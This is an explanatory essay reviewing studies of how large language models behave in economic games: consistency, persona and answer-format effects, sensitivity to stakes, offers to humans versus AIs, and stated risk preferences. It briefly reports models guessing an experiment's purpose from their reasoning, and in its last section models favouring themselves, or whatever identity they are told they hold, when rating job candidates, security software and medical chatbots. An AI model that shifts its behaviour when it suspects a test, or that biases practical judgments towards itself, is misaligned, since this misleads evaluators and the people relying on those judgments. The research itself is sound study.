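A model can be perfectly consistent within each version of an experiment and still choose differently from one version to the next. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for consistency both within and across versions. Each model made 25 decisions like Andreoni and Miller's, dividing 100 points between itself and another player at different exchange rates. The table gives the models' average consistency scores within versions. In earlier experiments of this kind, people averaged between 0.860 and 0.967.

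| How the questions appeared | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, any whole number | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
| All 25 in one prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.756 | 0.889 |
| One at a time, multiple choice | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.936 | 0.916 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek were more consistent than most people no matter how the questions were presented, while the two small models were much less consistent when they had to answer all 25 questions at once.

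A high score is weaker evidence of a preference than it seems, because a model that always answers "50" gets a perfect one. Someone who wanted to maximise the product of the two payoffs would also give each player half the points, whatever they were worth, so these choices fit a ranking. The choices themselves can help distinguish a habit from a concern for equality. If points are worth three times as much to the dictator as to the other player, a dictator who wants equal payoffs gives away three-quarters of them, while one who answers "half" out of habit gives away half. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 14% of the students equalised the payoffs every time.

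The study then gave the models 14 personas that specified gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation. None significantly changed any model's consistency, but personas changed the models' choices in 36% of 280 comparisons across the dictator, ultimatum, public goods and bomb games. Occupations did so more often (48%) than the other characteristics (26%). Personas changed responders' choices in the ultimatum game most often (52%) and contributions to the public good least often (12.5%).

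The models thus seem able to take on a different set of preferences without becoming less coherent. This fits better with the idea that a model holds many identities than with the idea that it has one fixed preference. But a persona tells the model whose choice to make, so adding one isn't an irrelevant change like swapping in a synonym. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that a single persona sentence could remove, weaken or reverse well-known psychological effects in models, depending on the effect. The paper treats this as obedience to an instruction rather than evidence that the model simulates a trait, partly because the sentence used some of the same words as the behaviours being measured.

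Changing the answer format affected the models' choices at least as often as changing the persona did, although it should matter less. When the models had to pick from 21 listed amounts instead of writing any number, 11 of 20 average choices changed significantly. Some of this was unavoidable. As responder in the ultimatum game, GPT-4o had set its minimum acceptable offer at $1 in every run, but the list went up in steps of $5 and did not include $1. The number of significant changes also doesn't show how large they were, and even a tiny shift is significant for a model that had given the same answer 100 times. The study suggests two further causes. A list of options may resemble questionnaires in a model's training text, or it may give the model clues about the purpose of the experiment.

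### When one change brings others with it

A model may also respond to a small change because it infers something else about the situation from that change. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, show this with prices. They asked GPT-4o mini whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal price, and put the same questions to about 1,000 Americans.

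Changing the price in a prompt can also change the unstated details that a language model fills in. A person taking a survey remembers what Coke usually costs, whatever price the researcher has drawn, but the model has only the prompt. When Gui and Toubia asked a model to fill in missing details, a higher stated price led to a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a rival brand, and a longer time before the product expired. If the prompt prices a 12-pack of Coca-Cola at $13, when it normally cost $8.26, the model may therefore not treat it as expensive. At $2, the model may treat it as old stock in a cheap shop.

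Human demand fell as the price rose, but the model's demand first rose and then fell, even without the free products. In an experiment with people, random assignment ensures that nothing else changes with the price. When a researcher randomizes the price shown to a model, other things can still change, because the model infers them from the price. Gui and Toubia explain that the prompt could mean either "What happens if we set the price at $13?" or "What do customers do in shops where Coke costs $13?" Most of a model's training text describes the second kind of situation.

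Stating everything the model might otherwise assume can give some details too much weight. When Gui and Toubia fixed the rival's price at $8.26, their simulated customers always bought Coke at or below that price and never above it. Real shoppers don't all check the rival's price, but mentioning it made it decisive for the simulated customers. Adding facts about the customers helped only up to a point. With 14 demographic facts, the average error in the predicted share of buyers was 22 percentage points. Adding a measure of how readily each person spends money cut the error to 10 points, but it was back up to 19 after further additions such as financial literacy and personality.

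Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment instead. In their revised prompt, they state that the price is random, give its range, and explain that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know it is random. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. GPT-4o mini's error fell from 53 points to 40, which is still very large, because always predicting that half of customers will buy would never be off by more than 50 points. Training the model on the human answers helped much more, cutting the error to 13 points with the ordinary prompt and to 11 when both training and testing used the revised one.

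An obvious objection to this remedy is that a model that knows the price is random can easily guess that sales should fall as the price rises. It might then repeat the law of demand without having learned anything about Coke drinkers. Experimenters hide a study's design from human participants to keep them from acting on such guesses. Gui and Toubia acknowledge that this blinding protects against guessing in people, but argue that in simulations it may do more harm than good. Their results can't show whether the models guessed, because the obvious guess about prices was also correct. A better test would be an experiment in which people did the opposite of what most readers would expect.

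The revised prompt also replaces "You, AI, are a customer" with "an expert in predicting customer behavior". Some of the improvement may come from this change of role rather than from the information about random prices. Researchers can't use this prompt to study a model's own preferences, because the model is predicting what other people would choose.

The same problem applies to the dictator game. Gemini may have given away more "BTC" than "Bitcoin" because the abbreviation led it to imagine a different recipient or a different kind of conversation. In that case, its willingness to share with a given person might be stable even though its choices vary. Researchers could check by asking the model to describe the other player under each wording, as Gui and Toubia did when they asked about the rival's price.

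## Do the choices respond to stakes, to the other player and to the question asked?

Someone with a stable preference should make the same choice when a game is reworded, but may choose differently when the situation changes. A person who gives a stranger half of $10 may keep most of $10,000, give less to a computer than to a person, and expect other people to give less than they would. Experimenters can vary the stakes, the other player and the question, and check whether a model's responses change as people's do, change in some other direction, or stay the same.

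### Generosity or fear of rejection

A selfish player can make a large offer in the ultimatum game. Suppose a proposer expects the responder to accept an offer of 20% with a probability of 60%, and an offer of 40% for certain. Offering 20% earns the proposer 0.6 × 80%, or 48% of the sum on average, while offering 40% earns 60%. A selfish proposer therefore offers 40%, but would give nothing as a dictator. A player who wants equal payoffs gives half in both games. The amount a player offers in the ultimatum game beyond what they give as a dictator therefore measures their fear of rejection.

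In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models play both games for five sums between 20 and 200,000 Indian rupees. They took the instructions from an experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in Northeast India and published in 2011. Each model made 150 choices for each combination of game, sum and starting wealth. The table gives the average share across the sums.

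| Model | Given as dictator | Offered in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |

Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer, than in the dictator game, where they can't. Opus gave almost nothing as a dictator, so its ultimatum offers look like caution rather than kindness. The study's text lists GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, but its appendix gives identifiers for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so it isn't certain which versions played.

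Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models don't understand the veto. GPT-4, for instance, gave away half in the dictator game, where it could safely keep everything, and much less in the ultimatum game, where a low offer could leave it with nothing. But the instructions may explain this behavior. Andersen and colleagues wrote them to elicit low offers. In the ultimatum version, they argue at length that a responder should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the minimum. They also recommend the minimum in the dictator version, but more briefly. GPT-4 may have understood the veto and been persuaded that nobody would use it.

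DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning, and in two published examples it clearly understood the veto. It recalled that proposers in experiments tend to offer 30% to 40%, then went back and forth between that figure, the recommended minimum and what the user might want to see. It wrote that "maybe the experiment is testing whether participants follow the rational advice given". R1 settled on about 5 of the 20 rupees in both examples, although its most common offer in the study was a single rupee. The reasoning shows that R1 was recalling experiments and guessing at the purpose of this one, but it may not show what determined the offer.

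Models may also look less self-interested when they answer simple questions than when they play a game. Abels and colleagues estimated models' preferences from simple questions and found that all the models earned more for themselves in strategic games than those preferences predicted. Higher earnings don't necessarily show selfishness, since in some of these games a player's own best move also helped the others.

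### Larger sums

The villagers offered a smaller share as the sum grew. Their average offer was 24% of 20 rupees, 17% of 200, 14% of 2,000 and 12% of 20,000. The largest sum was about 1,600 hours' wages, and only 24 proposers played for it, so the 12% figure is rough.

Of the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a smaller share each time the stakes rose, and it started at 6%. Sonnet 4.5 behaved more strangely as a dictator, giving exactly half of 20 and 200 rupees, exactly 20% of 2,000, an average of 35% of 20,000, and exactly half of 200,000.

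Even this pattern is consistent in the economist's sense. From 2,000 rupees, Sonnet kept 1,600 and gave the other player 400. That outcome wasn't available when it had only 200 rupees to divide, so the two choices can't conflict. Some ranking of outcomes fits any pattern of giving across different sums, so changing the stakes alone can't refute the own-preference reading. It can, however, show that the preference would have to be very odd. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that a player gives the same share of every sum, and no familiar motive would lead a player to give half, then a fifth, then half again.

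In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found similar oddities in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with penalties instead of prizes. Each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets none and the cooperator gets 10. The researchers multiplied these numbers by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which doesn't change the best choice for a player who cares only about the penalties.

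All five models changed how much they cooperated across the ten scales, but in different ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 37% and 45% of the time, and Grok 4.20 between 27% and 91%. Cooperation changed most when the stakes were small fractions, such as a penalty of 0.02. People also respond to stakes in this game, but the effects are usually modest and depend on the sums being large relative to income. A model that reacts mainly to decimals is probably responding to how the numbers look.

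The scale of the penalties also changed the effect of a persona. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt said "You are selfish" than if it said "You are cooperative". At larger scales, Claude and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more with the cooperative persona, but Qwen3 235B and Grok still cooperated more with the selfish one. Perhaps the word "cooperative" misled them, because the game is set in a police interrogation, where a cooperative suspect is one who talks, but that would not explain why the effect reversed with scale for Claude and Gemini.

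Newer models respond to stakes more sensibly when they choose between gambles. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of two prizes, such as $5 and $15. They looked for the sure amount that each model valued as much as the gamble, and raised the gamble's average value from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the average value to avoid the risk when that value was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from nothing to 8%. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B were nearly indifferent to risk at all stakes.

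People also become more cautious as the stakes rise, especially when the money is real. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the four newer models may have learned this pattern from human text, or that post-training made them more careful with serious decisions. The caution could equally be the models' own preference, if each further million is worth less to them than the last.

### Nobody pays the model

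Andersen and colleagues' instructions include a promise that participants will receive everything they earn in cash. The villagers were paid, but the models were not. A model loses nothing by giving everything away, and raising the stakes only changes a number in its prompt. If its choices stay the same as the stakes rise, it may have a fixed preference or may be ignoring the money.

Imaginary money has some effect on models' choices. When the prompt mentioned that GPT-4 already had 493 rupees, it offered about 15 percentage points less in the ultimatum game. Most of the other models also offered less, whereas prior wealth had no significant effect on the villagers. But the promise of payment seems to matter little. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* removed it from the prompts, and GPT-4o's consistency score for risky choices fell by only 0.004.

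Mikaelson and colleagues tried rewards that might matter more to a model. In some prompts, the number of tokens a model won determined how many processor cores it would get for future tasks, or how strongly its future answers would be steered towards being helpful. In others, the tokens became money for a person. Eight of the nine models changed their choices in at least one of these conditions, and 18 of the 20 reliable changes were towards caution. People also become more cautious when stakes are real. However, the prompts only described these rewards, and the researchers can't tell whether the models treated them as real.

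### Offers to people and to other AIs

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) told models whether the responder in an ultimatum game was a person or another AI. They tested five small or medium-sized open models and GPT-5 mini with sums from $10 to $10,000.

They also calculated the share of the best possible payoff that each offer gave up. They assumed that a person accepts only offers of 25% or more, and that an AI accepts any offer the model itself had called acceptable as a responder. With $100 and a human responder, the best payoff is $75. A proposer who offers $50 keeps $50 and gives up a third of the best payoff, while one who offers $20 is rejected and gives up all of it.

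The table covers the prompts in which the model played for itself. The average offers are those implied by Araujo and Uhlig's regressions.

| Model | Offer to an AI | Offer to a person | Payoff forgone with an AI | Payoff forgone with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 30% | 50% | 28% | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28% | 20% | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7% | 18% | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 83% | 47% | 77% |
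| Llama 3.3 70B | over 90% | 73% | 96% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 67% | 11% | 65% |

Four of the six models offered people more than they offered AIs. The DeepSeek model offered a person half of any sum, but the share it offered an AI fell from about half of $10 to about 6% of $10,000.

Araujo and Uhlig suspect that post-training made the models too polite to maximise profit. That might explain why Llama 3.2 gave people more than 80%, but not why GPT-5 mini lost 60% of its possible payoff, since its offers to people were often below the assumed threshold. If people do accept 15%, GPT-5 mini did much better than the table shows. The models' explanations don't fit simple politeness either, since many of them defended generous offers as a way to avoid rejection.

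### Can data on people explain the difference?

In most ultimatum experiments, both players are people. A model that had learned only from those experiments would have no basis for treating an AI differently from a person. A supporter of the population reading has to explain the difference by other training text, perhaps studies of people playing against machines. People show less concern for fairness towards machines, according to research cited in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*. A model that imitated them would offer more to people than to AIs, as four of the six models did.

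But it isn't obvious whom a model should imitate when the prompt says that it is playing for itself. If it acts as a person, another AI player is an outsider, but if it treats AIs as people treat members of their own group, the other AI is an insider and should get more. Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B offered AIs more on average, but the population reading could explain either result unless its supporters say in advance whom the model stands in for.

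An offer in the ultimatum game also depends on how much the proposer cares about the responder and on what they expect the responder to accept. GPT-5 mini would itself accept almost any positive amount. If it expects the same of other AIs, it can offer them less without caring about them less.

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) shows how much such expectations matter. Kim told 28 models that their opponents in the beauty contest were people, AI models or "AI models like you". For 21 of the models, the typical guess was about 20 against people and lower against AIs. Against AIs, 12 of those 21 usually guessed zero, the equilibrium. Kim calls this self-awareness, but a model could produce this result just by believing that AIs reason further ahead than people do. Adding "like you" made little difference. People seem to share the belief, since they also chose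 lower numbers against language models in an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes, which Teo cites.

Players in the dictator game don't have to guess what the recipient will accept, but a model may still treat recipients differently. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models could share 30 cents with someone who either judged individuals by statistics about their group or treated everyone alike. The median person gave nothing to the recipient who relied on statistics and 15 cents to the one who treated everyone alike, though people's choices overlapped considerably between the two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave exactly the median amounts every time, so it favored the same recipient as people did but without the variation found in a population. GPT-4o's median was 15 cents for both recipients.

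Text about a group can also change how a model treats its members. *Social Priors* (2026) trained models on text that described AI users as prosocial or antisocial, then had the models play the trust game. After ten exchanges in which the other player had returned money, models trained on the antisocial descriptions sent $7.30 to a person described in general terms but $3.70 to a user of an AI assistant. Models trained on the prosocial descriptions sent about $8.60 to both. A model may therefore treat recipients differently because of what its training text said about them, and a developer could cause this without meaning to.

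### What people think a model should do

A model may also follow a norm that people apply specifically to AIs. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, British participants rated splits of £10 and earned a bonus for giving the most common rating, which encouraged them to report what others thought rather than their own opinions.

Raters preferred an even split from people and models alike, but they rated eight of the eleven possible splits lower when a model acting for someone made them. The largest difference was for giving £4, which scored 0.21 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. Ratings for giving £8 or more did not clearly differ. A model that followed these judgments would have more reason than a person to avoid keeping the larger share. Its choices would differ from people's because it had learned what people expect of it, and comparing them with the choices of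 human dictators would not reveal this reason.

The study also asked Americans about rejections in the ultimatum game. They considered it no less appropriate for a model than for a person to reject an offer, so they don't simply expect models to accept whatever they are offered. They were also more accepting of someone rejecting a generous offer if a model had made the offer.

These ratings date from September and October 2025, after developers had trained many of the models in the experiments, so they can at most reflect attitudes already in the training data. The norm also concerns a model acting for someone else, so models that followed it should be especially careful not to be stingy when advising a person. But four of Araujo and Uhlig's six models gave away less as advisers than when playing for themselves. The norm may still explain some default choices in which a model divides its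 own money, if models extend it to those cases.

### What would you choose, and what would a person choose?

If a model's own choices are samples of human behaviour, it should give much the same answers when asked what a person would choose. Mikaelson and colleagues came close to testing this by having nine models choose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble worth ten tokens on average. The models chose for themselves, for a person or for another AI, and in the last two cases they were to estimate what the other would prefer. The table gives the sure amount that the models treated as equal to the gamble. The sure amounts rose in whole tokens, so a value of about 9.5 means that the model was indifferent to risk, and lower values mean more caution.

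| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

These five models were all more cautious for a person than for themselves. The other four (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B) made no clear distinction.

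The gap counts against the population reading of the default choices. Kimi K3 apparently represents people as cautious but doesn't choose cautiously itself, so its own choices aren't its best estimate of what people do. The choices may not express a preference either, because Kimi might calculate the average payoff whenever the prompt doesn't mention anyone's tastes, or play the role of an AI that is supposed to be rational.

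The gap also doesn't show that the estimates are right, because Mikaelson and colleagues had no human answers to the same gambles. Some of the caution may come from a sense of responsibility instead of an estimate, since people are often more careful with someone else's money than with their own, and a model might be too. Asking what a typical person would choose for themselves, with nothing depending on the answer, would remove that responsibility and leave only the estimate.

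The absence of a gap is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol was indifferent to risk for everyone, but people tend to avoid risk, so it probably wasn't simulating people in either case.

The closest comparison of predictions and choices about sharing comes from two studies of GPT-4. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) had it predict giving in 94 versions of the standard dictator game. People gave 30.6% on average, and GPT-4 overestimated this. When Mei and colleagues had GPT-4 play the game itself, it always gave half, which is also more than people gave. GPT-4 may have assumed that people share as it does. The overly accurate predictions of people's general knowledge that Liang discusses may have a similar cause. A match between a model's choice and its prediction could therefore mean that the choice imitates people or that the prediction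 copies the choice, and we can tell which only with human data.

Polachek and colleagues found another problem with asking a model to behave like a person. All of their prompts began by telling the model to respond as if it were human, and one version of the ultimatum game repeated this just before the answer. The repetition raised offers in seven of the ten models. Offers from Kimi K1.5, Opus 4.1 and GPT-4 rose from between 5% and 22% to roughly 35% to 40%, and Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 30% every time. The villagers, whose instructions were the same except for the sentences about being human, offered 19% on average.

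The models seem to have imitated the textbook proposer, who offers about 40%, rather than people who had just read an argument for offering the minimum. The recall-or-role reading predicts this for a persona. It also fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that asking aligned models to predict a participant didn't help them catch up with base models.

### Telling a model who it is

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, changed the player's own identity. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had them write one of two names, such as GPT or Claude, after each. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o put "GPT" with pleasant words and "Claude" with unpleasant ones 90% of the time. Through the API, which adds no system prompt, it did so 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

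GPT-4o favoured ChatGPT again when Lehr and colleagues added a line telling it that it was ChatGPT. When told it was Claude, it favoured Claude in more than 99% of its answers. Other models showed the same pattern, although giving Gemini 2.0 Flash a false identity sometimes removed its bias without reversing it. Models even favoured an invented model called Kingo when told that they were Kingo.

The assigned identity also affected practical judgments. Models rated job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. In 20 of 24 comparisons, they gave higher scores to the option linked to the model they had been told they were. Most of these differences were less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

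Lehr and colleagues argue that this is more than role-play, because telling the models to be neutral hardly reduced the bias. That isn't decisive, since a model told that it is ChatGPT and should be unbiased still has a character to play. Their better evidence is that models also paired words such as "me" with pleasant words when the prompt gave them no identity. The models may have a fairly stable tendency to favour themselves, while one line in the prompt determines which identity they treat as their own.

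None of the 72 experiments involved dividing money. If the tendency extends to economic games, a model might give more to a recipient that shares its name, and change whom it favours when the prompt gives it a different name. A preference for equal payoffs should not depend on the name. Until someone runs that test, researchers who compare a chatbot's website with its programming interface should consider that the same model may have information about its identity in only one of them.
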